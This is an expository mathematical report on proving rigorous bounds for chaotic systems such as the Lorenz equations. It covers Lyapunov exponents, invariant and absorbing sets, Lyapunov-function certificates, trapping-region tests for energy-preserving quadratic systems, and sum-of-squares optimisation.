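# Absorbing sets, conserved quantities and Lyapunov bounds that hold despite chaos

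## Chaos and the kinds of guarantee it leaves intact

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule for how the state changes over time. In a chaotic system, the motion stays bounded and follows a fixed rule with no randomness, yet two trajectories that start almost together separate exponentially on average, so no forecast of an individual trajectory stays accurate for long. Some facts still hold for every trajectory. For example, the state may never leave a known region, or the long-run average of some quantity may have an upper bound. Mathematicians prove most such facts by checking an inequality at each possible state, without following the motion.

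### The Lorenz equations

The usual example comes from meteorology. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, asked whether a fluid under perfectly steady heating could move in a way that never repeats. He took an existing model of convection, the overturning of a fluid layer warmed from below, and cut it down to three variables:

x' = σ(y − x)

y' = rx − y − xz

z' = xy − βz

A prime marks a rate of change with time. In *The Lorenz System*, Knill explains that x is proportional to the strength of the convective motion, y to the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z to the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line. The constants describe the fluid, its heating and the shape of the cell. Lorenz's values, σ = 10, r = 28 and β = 8/3, are still standard, and the numbers below are based on them.

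The state is a point (x, y, z) in three-dimensional space. The equations assign a velocity to every point, and a trajectory is a path that follows these velocities. Because the right-hand sides are smooth, exactly one trajectory passes through each point, so the present state determines the whole future. The velocity is zero at three equilibria: the origin and two points near (8.5, 8.5, 27) and (−8.5, −8.5, 27). All three are unstable. A typical trajectory loops around one of the two equilibria away from the origin for a while, crosses over, loops around the other, and never settles into a pattern.

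### How fast a forecast goes bad

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, so a small gap δ grows roughly like δe^(λt). To estimate it, one runs two nearby trajectories, records how much the gap grows, and resets the gap to a tiny value before it gets large. With β rounded to 2.66, *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* (2026) gives 0.906 ± 0.001 for the Lorenz system. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025) reports an average of 0.90642 over 100,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90628 to 0.90655. An older published value, 0.905630, falls just outside that interval, but the difference is too small to matter here.

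The time for a gap to grow from δ to D follows at once, and *How to test for partially predictable chaos* (2016) calls it the Lyapunov prediction time:

T = ln(D/δ) / λ

Two unrelated states of the Lorenz system typically lie ten or more units apart. For a starting error of one millionth, D = 10 gives T = 16.1/0.906, or about 17.8 time units, and D = 24, the distance between the two outer equilibria, gives about 18.8. A forecast that starts out accurate to six decimal places is therefore worthless after roughly 18 time units. Goluskin (2018), in *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*, followed one trajectory for 10 million time units and counted more than 13 million loops, so 18 units is about two dozen loops.

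Better measurement extends the forecast only a little. Reducing the starting error a thousandfold adds ln(1000)/0.906, or 7.6 time units, and a further thousandfold reduction adds the same amount.

These figures are averages, and single forecasts can do much better or worse. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* stresses that error growth rates vary widely across the state space, and that growth stops once the gap between trajectories is about as large as the region in which they move. Two trajectories that have lost all resemblance to each other still remain in that bounded region, so error growth does not invalidate the bound.

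### Checking every trajectory without computing one

We can prove that trajectories stay in a region even though computed trajectories go wrong after two dozen loops. A trajectory is continuous, so it can leave a region only by crossing the boundary, which requires moving outward at some point. If the arrows point inward on the whole boundary, no trajectory can leave, however tangled or unpredictable the motion inside is.

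Nagumo (1942) turned this picture into an exact criterion. Let S be a closed set, and suppose the equation x' = f(x) has a unique solution from each starting state. Trajectories that start in S stay in S if and only if, at every boundary point x, the arrow f(x) belongs to the tangent cone of S at x. This cone consists of the directions that lead into S or run along its edge; formally, it contains v if the distance from x + hv to S, divided by h, comes arbitrarily close to zero as h shrinks to zero. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) notes that interior points need no check, since every direction is allowed there. Livesay (2025) explains in *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* that the condition is useful in practice because it involves only S and f, whereas the definition of invariance involves solutions, for which there is usually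 no formula.

For common shapes, the condition reduces to a short inequality. If S is the region where g ≤ 0, for a smooth function g whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the condition is ∇g·f ≤ 0 wherever g = 0. *Positive Invariance Condition for Continuous Dynamical Systems Based on Nagumo Theorem* (Song, 2022) gives the standard cases. For an ellipsoid xᵀQx ≤ 1, the condition is xᵀQf(x) ≤ 0 at each point of the surface. For a region with flat faces aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, it is aᵢ·f(x) ≤ 0 on each face, and at a corner the inequalities for all the faces that meet there must hold.

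The Lorenz equations illustrate this check. The z-axis passes because x' and y' are zero wherever x and y are both zero, so a state on the axis stays on it. The half-space z ≥ 0 fails because on the plane z = 0 the third equation reduces to z' = xy, which is negative wherever x and y have opposite signs. Yet, as Goluskin points out, every trajectory ends up approaching states with z ≥ 0. A failed check therefore rules out a candidate set but leaves open whether the long-run motion satisfies the same bound. Often a set of a different shape will pass, and for the Lorenz system a large enough ball centred high on the z-axis does.

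The test can fail when solutions are not unique. The equation x' = √|x| has an arrow of length zero at x = 0, so the set x ≤ 0 passes the test, but x = t²/4 is also a solution starting from 0, and it leaves the set. Smooth equations such as Lorenz's have unique solutions. If an equation changes with time, the set must pass the test at all times. In Livesay's example, x' = 1 − t on the set x ≥ 0, the arrow at the boundary points inward at first and outward after t = 1. The conclusion applies only to the equations and does not show whether three variables describe a real layer of fluid.

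### Invariant, trapping, absorbing, attracting

Authors differ in how they use the following four terms. In this report, an *invariant set* is one that trajectories starting in it never leave (many authors write "forward-invariant" or "positively invariant"). A *trapping region* is an invariant set that is also closed and bounded. An *absorbing set* is a bounded set that trajectories from any bounded set of starting states enter after a finite time and then stay in. The *global attractor* is the smallest closed set that attracts every bounded set of starting states.

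One equation is enough to separate them. Zelik (2022), in *Attractors. Then and now*, considers

y' = −y((y − 1)² − ε)

for a single variable y. With ε = 1/4 the equilibria are 0, 1/2 and 3/2. States below 1/2 move towards 0, and states above 1/2 move towards 3/2.

The half-line y ≥ 0 is invariant but unbounded, so it is not a trapping region. The interval from 1 to 2 is a trapping region because the flow points inward at both ends, but a trajectory from y = −1 goes to 0 and never comes near the interval. The interval from −1 to 2 is absorbing because everything outside it moves towards it at a speed bounded away from zero. The global attractor is the interval from 0 to 3/2. It is not absorbing, because a trajectory from y = 2 approaches 3/2 but never reaches it.

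The attractor is a whole interval, even though each trajectory ends at one of three points, because a global attractor must attract entire bounded sets uniformly. States that start very close to 1/2 take arbitrarily long to move away from it, so at any time, however late, some of them are still between those points.

Zelik uses the same equation to show a weakness of global attractors. For ε slightly below zero, the attractor is the single point 0, the only equilibrium. At ε = 0 it jumps to the whole interval from 0 to 1. The interval from −1 to 2 absorbs every trajectory in both cases. A loose absorbing set is therefore more useful to someone who wants a guarantee but knows ε only approximately.

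An absorbing set need not be invariant. *Homoclinic orbits, and self-excited and hidden attractors in a Lorenz-like system* (2015) notes that a trajectory that starts inside may leave for a finite time before it returns for good. For example, if trajectories in the plane spiral slowly inward and the absorbing set is a long thin ellipse around the centre, a trajectory that starts near the tip of the ellipse leaves through the long side and returns for good only after many turns. Anyone who needs a bound that holds from the start must also check that the set is invariant.

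*Global attractor and robust exponential attractors* (2024) restates the standard theorem that a system has a global attractor if its solutions depend continuously on the starting state and it has a compact absorbing set. In finitely many dimensions, "compact" means closed and bounded. The Lorenz system has an absorbing ellipsoid, and hence a global attractor, which Zelik describes as a fractal with dimension strictly between 2 and 3; a formula he quotes gives an upper bound of about 2.40. This global attractor contains the butterfly-shaped Lorenz attractor, whose existence Warwick Tucker established with a computer-assisted proof, as well as the two outer equilibria and the trajectories that spiral away from them. Zelik reports strong numerical evidence but no proof about whether it contains anything else, and the absorbing ellipsoid is valid either way.

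### Systems that lose energy and systems that keep it

Lorenz's paper also distinguishes two basic kinds of confinement. Let Q be a positive quantity such as energy. If Q is constant, each trajectory stays on the surface of constant Q where it started, and these surfaces may be nested closed shells. With friction and an outside source of energy, Q can change. If friction outweighs the source by a definite margin whenever Q is at or above some value Q₁, then Q must fall until the state enters the region Q < Q₁, where it then remains.

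Zelik writes the second case as an estimate on the size of the state u(t):

‖u(t)‖ ≤ q(‖u(0)‖)e^(−αt) + C

Here q is an increasing function, and α and C are positive constants. The first term depends on the initial state and decays to zero, while C is the same for every initial state. A conservative system has no such C, because its energy stays at its initial value, so any bound must depend on the initial state.

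Two small systems that Livesay discusses show the difference between invariant and absorbing sets. Under pure rotation in the plane, every closed disc centred at the origin is invariant, but none is absorbing. Under x' = −x, every state moves straight toward the origin, so each of these discs is both invariant and absorbing. Invariance is also fragile in the rotating system, where any constant push, however weak, carries some states out of the unit disc. Under x' = −x, no state leaves that disc even when the push is half as strong as the inward pull at its edge.

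"Dissipative" here means having an absorbing set. Knill and many others apply the word to any flow that contracts volume, which is a different property. The Lorenz flow contracts volume at a rate of σ + 1 + β = 13.67, so a blob of starting states shrinks to about 1/860,000 of its volume in each time unit. But contracting volume is not enough to keep trajectories bounded. The system x' = x, y' = −2y contracts area, yet nearly all of its trajectories run off to infinity.

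Knill warns his students about a second confusion in the vocabulary, between Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov exponent is an average along a trajectory, and for nonperiodic trajectories it can only be computed numerically. A Lyapunov function is a function V of the state whose rate of change has a known sign, at least outside some region. That rate is ∇V·f, which can be calculated algebraically from the equations at each state. The Lorenz system has both a positive Lyapunov exponent and a Lyapunov function. The two are compatible because the exponent concerns the gap between two trajectories, while the function concerns where a single trajectory can go. A Lyapunov function, together with the inequalities it must satisfy, is a *certificate*, which anyone can check without running a simulation.

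### What a guarantee can cover

The simplest guarantee is permanent confinement, meaning that every trajectory that starts in a trapping region stays there. This does not determine where in the region the state will be, and the region can be far larger than the part that trajectories visit. For example, the Lorenz attractor has zero volume, but the trapping ellipsoid around it is solid.

In systems without friction, permanent confinement often cannot be guaranteed. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that certain quantities drift so slowly that the state stays near its starting conditions for a very long time, which can grow exponentially as the disturbance causing the drift gets weaker. After that time, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the state may move far from where it started.

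Other bounds limit only long-run averages. On every trajectory of the Lorenz system, the long-run mean of z is at most r − 1 = 27, a result that Goluskin attributes to Malkus. Chaotic trajectories repeatedly exceed z = 27, and the bound doesn't limit individual excursions or determine how long the average takes to settle. The bound must also hold for exceptional trajectories, including the two unstable outer equilibria, where z = 27 but almost no trajectory ends up. Goluskin observes that such bounds are therefore always at least slightly loose for typical chaotic motion.

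A bound on extremes limits the largest value that a chosen quantity ever reaches from a given set of initial states. Designers usually need this kind of bound for a load or a temperature, and it can be much tighter than any bound derived from a trapping region. It does not determine when or how often the quantity comes near its limit.

The last form of guarantee applies where someone can act on the system, and it is the only one in which the limit is chosen. An engineer picks a region, then has a controller adjust the motion near the boundary so that it never points outward. This works only if the motors are strong enough to redirect the motion, the sensors measure the state correctly, and the model is good enough to show which way the system is heading. The guarantee also covers only staying inside the region, not whether the machine gets anything done there.

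## Trapping regions proved with a Lyapunov function

With the squared distance from a well-chosen point as a Lyapunov function, a few lines of algebra prove that the Lorenz system has an absorbing ball.

### The Lorenz ball by hand

Take the squared distance from the point (0, 0, σ + r), which is (0, 0, 38) for Lorenz's constants:

V = x² + y² + (z − σ − r)²

By the chain rule, V' = 2xx' + 2yy' + 2(z − σ − r)z'. Now substitute the Lorenz equations. The second equation contributes −2xyz and the third contributes +2xyz, so the cubic terms cancel. The product xy appears with coefficients 2σ, 2r and −2(σ + r), which also add up to zero, and this is the reason for the odd-looking choice of centre. What remains is

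V' = −2σx² − 2y² − 2βz² + 2β(σ + r)z

Only the last term can be positive. It grows in proportion to z while the others grow as squares, so V' is negative far from the centre. To find out how far, add 2V to both sides:

V' + 2V = −2(σ − 1)x² − 2(β − 1)z² + 2(β − 2)(σ + r)z + 2(σ + r)²

If σ ≥ 1, the x² term is never positive. If β > 1, the terms in z form a downward parabola, and its highest value is β²(σ + r)²/(2(β − 1)). Writing 2K for this value gives an inequality that holds at every state:

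V' ≤ −2V + 2K, with K = β²(σ + r)²/(4(β − 1))

It follows that V(t) − K ≤ (V(0) − K)e^(−2t), so trajectories approach the ball of radius √K = β(σ + r)/(2√(β − 1)). For Lorenz's constants this radius is 152/√15, or about 39.25. A trajectory that starts 1,000 units from the centre comes within 40 units of it in at most 4.9 time units, and one that starts a million units away does so in at most 11.8. The ball of radius 40 is therefore absorbing. This V cannot give a faster rate, because adding a larger multiple of V to dV/dt would leave a positive y² term with no upper limit.

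The inequality also shows that Lorenz solutions cannot reach infinity in finite time, since V never exceeds the larger of V(0) and K. Knill points out that solutions of x' = x², which is also a smooth equation, can.

V increases only inside the ellipsoid σx² + y² + β(z − 19)² < 19²β, whose semi-axes are 9.8 in x, 31.0 in y and 19 in z. The ball of radius 39.25 is the smallest one centred at (0, 0, 38) that contains this ellipsoid, and the two surfaces touch at (0, ±24.8, 7.6). Any smaller ball with the same centre has part of its surface inside the ellipsoid, where trajectories cross outward, so it is not invariant.

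Röbenack, Voßwinkel and Richter (2018), in *Automatic Generation of Bounds for Polynomial Systems*, trace this radius to a 1987 paper by Leonov, Bunin and Koksch, then consider other quadratic functions. Lowering the centre to z = 36.12 reduces the radius slightly, to 38.16. The ellipsoids that Knill uses, on which rx² + σy² + σ(z − 2r)² is constant, give a trapping region with nearly twice the volume of the original ball. A random search over weights and centres found an ellipsoid about 13% smaller than the original ball. All the ellipsoids that worked had equal weights on y² and on the squared z-distance from the centre. With unequal weights, V' contains a multiple of xyz, and this cubic term outgrows every quadratic term far from the centre. Polynomials of higher degree give tighter bounds. *Bounding extrema over global attractors using polynomial optimisation* (2018) uses a sixth-degree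 polynomial to prove that a ball of radius 32.70 contains the global attractor.

### Why the nonlinear terms drop out

The cancellation of xyz is common to a large class of equations, which have the form

u' = c + Lu + N(u)

Here u is the vector of state variables, c is a constant vector, L is a matrix and N(u) is a vector of quadratic terms. The quadratic part *preserves energy*, or is *lossless*, if u·N(u) = 0 for every u. It then acts at right angles to u, so it can change the state's direction from the origin but not its distance. For the Lorenz system, N = (0, −xz, xy), so u·N(u) = −xyz + xyz = 0.

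Many such equations come from fluid mechanics. A Galerkin model describes a flow as a fixed base flow plus a few fixed patterns whose strengths change over time, and u lists those strengths. *On long-term boundedness of Galerkin models* (Schlegel and Noack, 2013) shows that N preserves energy for incompressible flow under many of the usual boundary conditions.

Suppose we measure distance from another point m and write w = u − m. The equation becomes

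w' = d(m) + A(m)w + N(w)

The vector d(m) = c + Lm + N(m) is the velocity at m. N is the same function as before, so it is still at right angles to w. But expanding N(m + w) also produces terms linear in w, and these join L to form the new matrix A(m). Half the squared distance from m therefore changes at the rate

d(m)·w + wᵀA_s(m)w

where A_s(m), the symmetric part of A(m), is the average of A(m) and its transpose. It equals L_s − (m₁Q₁ + … + mₙQₙ), where L_s is the symmetric part of L and Q_k is the symmetric matrix of coefficients in the k-th quadratic term. Moving the centre thus leaves the cubic cancellation intact and supplies n adjustable numbers with which to make the quadratic part negative.

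The Schlegel–Noack test is whether some m makes A_s(m) negative definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are negative. If so, every trajectory outside some ball around m moves steadily closer to m, and the system is *ultimately bounded*, meaning that it has an absorbing set. If there is no such m, no point has a ball around it with this property.

A radius follows from two estimates. The term d·w is at most ‖d‖‖w‖, and wᵀA_s w is at most −|λ₁|‖w‖², where λ₁ is the eigenvalue closest to zero. So the distance decreases whenever it exceeds

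R = ‖d(m)‖/|λ₁|

Schlegel and Noack's smallest example is u₁' = −u₁ + u₂², u₂' = u₂ − u₁u₂. The energy measured from the origin grows along the u₂ axis. When the origin is shifted to m = (2, 0), the symmetric part of the linear term has both eigenvalues equal to −1, and the constant term d has norm 2. Every trajectory therefore ends up in the disc of radius 2 around m, even though the system has two stable equilibria.

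For Lorenz, L_s contains the entry (σ + r)/2 = 19 linking x and y, which gives it an eigenvalue of about +14. Moving the centre up to z = m₃ changes the entry to (38 − m₃)/2. The test succeeds exactly when m₃ is within 2√10 of 38, that is, between about 31.7 and 44.3. At m₃ = 38 the entry vanishes and the eigenvalues are −10, −1 and −8/3. The formula then gives R = 101.33/1, which is much worse than 39.25, because it covers the worst case, where d points along the most weakly damped direction. Here that direction is y, but d points along z.

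### Searching for the centre

With three variables we can guess m, but with twenty we need a computer. Schlegel and Noack proposed simulated annealing, a randomised search that may miss a good m. Liao, Heide and colleagues (2024), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems*, replaced it with a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must have no positive eigenvalues:

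minimise a over m and a, subject to A_s(m) − aI having no positive eigenvalue

The minimum is the smallest value that the largest eigenvalue of A_s(m) can take over all choices of m. Because A_s(m) is affine in m, the problem is convex, and standard solvers find the global optimum up to numerical tolerance. A trapping ball of the required kind exists exactly when the minimum is negative. An ordinary desktop computer can solve the problem for systems of around a hundred variables.

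A second semidefinite program finds the smallest such ball around a given m by maximizing the distance from m over the points where that distance is not decreasing. For Lorenz, the radius is 39.25, which agrees with the hand calculation.

Liao and colleagues also note that the original paper printed the radius formula incorrectly. For the Lorenz system, the printed formula gives a ball of radius about 32 centred at z = 38. This radius is too small, because the origin is an equilibrium 38 units from the centre, so a trajectory that starts there never enters the ball.

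The two programs still do not find the smallest ball overall. The first minimises an eigenvalue rather than the radius, and for the Lorenz system it returns m₃ = 38, although m₃ = 36.12 gives a smaller ball. Minimising the radius over all centres introduces cubic terms, and no known efficient method guarantees an optimal solution.

### A converse that fails in three dimensions

Some bounded systems fail the test. If u' = 0, for example, every trajectory stays where it starts, so it is bounded but never approaches any centre. Schlegel and Noack's second theorem was supposed to limit such exceptions to systems whose nonlinearity is not *effective*. In a later formulation, the nonlinearity N is effective if there is no line, plane or larger linear subspace on which N is zero and trajectories that start there stay there. According to the theorem, if a system with an effective nonlinearity is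 bounded, then a suitable m exists, so failing the test would prove such a system unbounded.

Liao, Hemati and Seiler (2025), in *On Boundedness of Quadratic Dynamics with Energy-Preserving Nonlinearity*, confirmed this for two variables, provided that a largest eigenvalue of exactly zero also counts as a pass. With two variables, we can rotate the axes so that the second equation reads

u₂' = c₂ + l₂₁u₁ + l₂₂u₂ − q₀u₁², with q₀ > 0

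If l₂₂ ≤ 0, a suitable m exists. If l₂₂ > 0 and u₂ starts far enough below zero, then u₂' stays below −1 and u₂ decreases without bound. So in the plane, the test fails only if some trajectories escape to infinity.

With three variables this breaks down. The counterexample is

u₁' = −2u₁ + u₂ + u₂u₃

u₂' = −u₁ + 0.5u₂ + 3u₃ − u₁u₃

u₃' = −3u₂ − 3u₃

The quadratic terms preserve energy, since u₁u₂u₃ − u₂u₁u₃ = 0, and they are effective. But none of them contains u₂², so the middle diagonal entry of A_s(m) stays at 0.5 for every centre m. A state displaced far enough from any centre along the u₂ direction therefore moves away from it, so no ball can satisfy the trapping condition.

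Yet every trajectory converges to the origin. The proof uses a polynomial of degree four:

V = 136u₁² + 100u₂² + 50u₂u₃ + 70u₃² + 12u₁u₃² + u₃⁴

V is positive everywhere except at the origin. In its derivative, the terms in u₁u₂u₃ cancel because their coefficients are 272, −200 and −72, and the two terms in u₂u₃³ also cancel. The remaining terms give V' ≤ −0.1V, so V decays exponentially from any starting state. This is a much stronger property than boundedness, but the system still fails the test.

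The u₂ axis shows how both can be true. A state on this axis moves away from the origin at first, but the linear terms also give it a velocity of u₂ in the first variable and −3u₂ in the third, where the damping is strong. Its distance from the origin rises for a while and then falls. A ball proves boundedness only if the distance falls at every moment, whereas the quartic V weights the directions so that V does not increase during the brief rise in distance.

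The old proof left out these linear terms on the grounds that, far from the centre, the quadratic terms alone determine the direction in which the state lies. But N is zero on the u₂ axis. With the linear terms removed from the equation for the direction, a state on the axis stays on it and moves outward forever. Liao and colleagues leave open whether an extra assumption could rescue the theorem. Adding more variables to the example produces counterexamples in every higher dimension.

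### Ellipsoids in place of balls

One way to widen the test is to measure energy differently. In Bhattacharjee, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Regions for Quadratic Systems with Generalized Lossless Nonlinearities*, the quadratic part need only satisfy uᵀS N(u) = 0 for some matrix S, and ordinary energy preservation is the case where S is the identity. If a symmetric positive definite matrix P satisfies this condition, then V = wᵀPw has no cubic terms in its derivative. The surfaces of constant V are ellipsoids, and the test becomes

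PA(m) + A(m)ᵀP negative definite

For the Lorenz system, the diagonal matrices P that qualify have equal weights on y and z. Röbenack and colleagues found this pattern by random search.

The wider condition covers systems that the ordinary test cannot handle. In a modified Lorenz–Stenflo system with four variables, one equation contains −xz and another 2xy, so the ordinary energy's rate of change includes an xyz term. Giving y² twice the weight of z² cancels that term. The resulting ellipsoid proves that every trajectory ends up within 50.94 units of the origin. The corresponding distance in 1,000 simulations was 42.34. Since simulations can miss the worst case, the proven bound is at most about 20% above the true one.

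For systems that the older methods could already handle, the improvement looks larger. In a six-variable model of airflow over a wing section, the radius drops from 1,637.56 to 430.6, and the guaranteed distance from the origin from 2,031.3 to 480.6. Bhattacharjee and colleagues credit the gain largely to requiring the centre m to lie within 50 units of the origin, whereas the earlier method's centre was almost 400 units away. Hardly any of the gain comes from using an ellipsoid, because P is almost a multiple of the identity and the ellipsoid is therefore nearly a ball. In a two-variable example, the radius falls from 0.289 to 0.0007 because the centre moves onto the system's stable equilibrium. The ellipsoid's shape plays no part there, since P is exactly the identity.

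With this extra freedom, P and m multiply each other in the test, so the problem is no longer convex. The method alternates between fixing P to solve for m and fixing m to solve for P. It can stop short of the best answer or fail to find a valid ellipsoid even when one exists.

### When no certificate turns up

A search may miss a certificate of the form it covers, and even a complete search can't rule out other forms, as the quartic example shows. *Dissipation Bounds and Hardness in Globally Asymptotically Stable Quadratic Systems* (2026) describes a family of systems with a related limitation. Their energy never increases, so boundedness is immediate. But when the origin attracts every trajectory, no strictly decreasing quadratic function can prove that it does, even close to the origin, and the lowest polynomial degree that works is four.

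Schlegel and Noack's own fluid models show that a negative result can be useful. For an eight-pattern model of the flow behind a cylinder, annealing found no suitable m in a box far larger than the region where the model oscillates regularly. The failed search alone would have been inconclusive, but simulations from some starting states ran off to infinity. Adding a ninth pattern, the difference between the average flow and the steady one, produced a model that passes the test. Modellers now also impose the test on equations they fit to data.

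A proof of escape needs an inequality of its own. Run Schlegel and Noack's two-variable example backwards in time:

u₁' = u₁ − u₂²

u₂' = −u₂ + u₁u₂

For every m, A_s(m) has an eigenvalue of at least 1, so no trapping ball exists. The first equation proves that trajectories escape. Once u₁ is negative, u₁' ≤ u₁, so u₁ goes to minus infinity at least exponentially fast.

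## Finding certificates by computer

A general polynomial of degree six in three variables has 84 coefficients, too many to choose by hand. A computer can choose them, but only if it can also tell whether the resulting expression is nonnegative at every state. The sum-of-squares method instead checks whether the expression is a sum of squared polynomials, which is easier to determine and guarantees that the expression is never negative.

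### The method on a small example

Take the system

x' = −x + y²

y' = −y³

and suppose we want to prove that every trajectory tends to the origin. We pick a form for V and leave one coefficient open, V = x² + ay². V must be positive away from the origin, so a > 0. It must also decrease along trajectories, so the following polynomial must be nonnegative:

−V' = 2x² − 2xy² + 2ay⁴

Up to constant factors, all three terms are products of x and y², so we collect x and y² in a vector b = (x, y²) and look for a symmetric matrix Q with −V' = bᵀQb. Matching coefficients gives Q₁₁ = 2, Q₂₂ = 2a and 2Q₁₂ = −2.

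If Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, it factors as LᵀL for some matrix L. Then bᵀQb = ‖Lb‖², which is a sum of squares, and every sum of squares arises in this way. A 2 × 2 symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite when its diagonal entries and its determinant are nonnegative. The determinant here is 4a − 1, so any a ≥ 1/4 will do. With a = 1,

−V' = 2(x − y²/2)² + (3/2)y⁴

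which anyone can confirm by expanding it. The right-hand side is zero only at the origin, so V keeps falling until the state gets there.

Larger problems follow the same steps, except that one monomial can come from several products. For example, x²y² is both (xy)² and x² times y². The polynomial therefore no longer determines Q, and the computer searches for a positive semidefinite matrix among all those that match the polynomial. The matching conditions are linear in the entries of Q and the coefficients of V, so the search is a semidefinite program.

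Some nonnegative polynomials, such as Motzkin's x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are not sums of squares, so the method can reject a V that is a valid certificate.

### Bounding extremes over an attractor

Goluskin (2018), in *Bounding extrema over global attractors using polynomial optimization*, used sums of squares to bound how large a quantity Φ, such as one coordinate, can be on the global attractor. His programme is

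minimise C over V and λ > 0, subject to

V − Φ ≥ 0

C − V − λ∇V·f ≥ 0

with both inequalities holding at every state. Wherever V is above C, the second inequality makes the excess shrink at least as fast as e^(−t/λ). Trajectories therefore approach the region V ≤ C, which must contain the global attractor. Since Φ ≤ V everywhere, Φ is at most C on the attractor. The hand-derived Lorenz ball satisfies the second inequality with λ = 1/2 and C = K.

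One Lorenz bound is small enough to work out by hand. The half-space z ≥ 0 is not invariant, but the programme can still prove that the attractor lies in it. Set Φ = −z and try V = −z + ax². The first inequality requires a ≥ 0. For Lorenz's constants, the left side of the second is

C + (1 − 8λ/3)z + λ(1 − 20a)xy + (20λ − 1)ax²

The expression has no y² or z² term to offset the terms in xy and z, so the coefficients of those terms must vanish. This gives λ = 3/8 and a = 1/20, leaving C + (13/40)x², which is nonnegative for C = 0. Therefore V ≤ 0 on the global attractor, which means z ≥ x²/20 there, and in particular z ≥ 0.

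For higher degrees, a semidefinite program does the algebra. It can optimise C and the coefficients of V together, because both constraints are linear in them. But λ multiplies those coefficients, so Goluskin solved the program separately for different fixed values of λ. He also rescaled the variables by a factor of 25 to keep the numbers near 1, which he found crucial for accuracy.

The table gives his upper bounds for the Lorenz coordinates, each divided by the coordinate's value at the positive outer equilibrium. The last row is the largest value he found on computed trajectories.

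| Degree of V | Bound on x | Bound on y | Bound on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9268 | 3.4081 | 2.1081 |
| 4 | 2.3378 | 3.2630 | 1.7943 |
| 6 | 2.3365 | 3.2630 | 1.7912 |
| Largest value found | 2.3365 | 3.2630 | 1.7912 |

In the original units, the limit on x falls from 33.3 to 19.8. A single quartic function gives a much tighter bound on x than the best earlier one, which combined two Lyapunov functions and was 3.180 on the table's scale.

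Simulation alone does not find these extremes accurately. Goluskin ran the equations from random starting states for ten million steps, or 50,000 time units, and the largest values matched the true extremes to only one or two digits. The extremes lie on the trajectories that leave the unstable equilibrium at the origin, and a typical chaotic trajectory very rarely passes close to the origin. He found the values in the last row by following those trajectories directly, but in a less familiar system nobody would know which trajectories to follow.

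A V that gives an excellent bound on one quantity can enclose the attractor loosely. The quartic region that gives the bound on x extends far beyond the attractor in other directions. Goluskin found the earlier ball of radius 32.70 by taking Φ to be the squared distance from a point on the z-axis and varying the point. The ball's centre is at z = 29.96, and raising the degree from six to eight changed the radius only after the fifth digit. *Using SOS for Optimal Semialgebraic Representation of Sets* (2018) aims to minimise the region's volume instead, with the Lorenz attractor as one of its examples. This is harder because the volume of the region V ≤ C is not a convex function of the coefficients.

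### Turning a numerical answer into a proof

Semidefinite solvers work with rounded numbers, so their answers typically violate the constraints slightly. In the hand-worked bound on z, an error of one billionth in λ leaves a small multiple of z in the final expression. However small its coefficient, that term becomes negative enough to outweigh any constant C as z grows large in one direction, so the inequality fails even though the printed answer looks correct to eight decimal places.

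The risk is greatest at the optimum, because Q usually has an eigenvalue of exactly zero there and a tiny error can make it negative. Goluskin's solver met its constraints to within a relative error of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and he states that the resulting bounds are not rigorous. The table and the ball of radius 32.70 are therefore strong numerical evidence, but not theorems. *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems* (2017) reports Lorenz computations with a solver that carries many more digits, which reduces the error but does not prove how small it is.

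Interval arithmetic supplies that proof by replacing each number with an interval that certainly contains it and rounding every operation outward. In his work on long-run averages, Goluskin used a program called VSDP, which takes an approximate solution and returns an interval guaranteed to contain the exact optimum. The upper end of that interval is a proven bound. It is always slightly too high, and for large problems it can be far too high or infinite. When the polynomial degree went from eight to ten, the proven bound on the average of y² rose from 1.1627 to 1.1649 times the equilibrium value. Allowing more polynomials can't raise the exact optimum, so the increase came from the numerical solution and its verification.

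The other method is to find an exact solution, with fractions or formulas instead of decimals. The two examples worked by hand above are exact, and a reader can check them by expanding brackets. The numerical solution still helps, because it suggests which terms of V to drop. But exact algebra becomes unmanageable as Q grows, so this method works only for small problems.

### Where the search runs out

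Testing whether a general polynomial is nonnegative is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Sums of squares avoid that problem, but their matrices grow quickly. For a polynomial of degree 2k in n variables, b can contain all (n + k)!/(n!k!) monomials of degree up to k. At degree eight, b can have 35 monomials for three variables, 715 for nine and 10,626 for twenty. Symmetries in the equations reduce these numbers somewhat.

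Goluskin reached the limit with a nine-variable model of a fluid on the verge of turbulence. His bound on the energy of the disturbance fell from 2.146 at degree two to 1.112 at degree eight and was still improving, but at degree ten numerical errors made the results unusable. The largest value in his simulations was 1.039.

The search can also fail to prove simple facts. Since z ≥ 0 on the Lorenz attractor, x²z is nonnegative there too. Yet the best lower bound Goluskin obtained directly for x²z, using polynomials of degree eight, was −0.0013 on the normalised scale.

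For some systems, no degree is high enough. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved this in 2011 for

x' = −x + xy

y' = −y

Every trajectory converges to the origin, and the Lyapunov function V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves it. No polynomial can. The solution that starts at (k, k), with k > 1, reaches (e^(k−1), 1) at time ln k. From (10, 10), for example, x rises to about 8,100 before it falls. A Lyapunov function would have to be smaller at (e^(k−1), 1) than at (k, k), however large k is. But a certificate of global stability must tend to infinity far from the origin, so a polynomial V would grow exponentially in k at the later point and only like a power of k at the starting point. Ahmadi and El Khadir show in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) that ratios of polynomials fail here as well.

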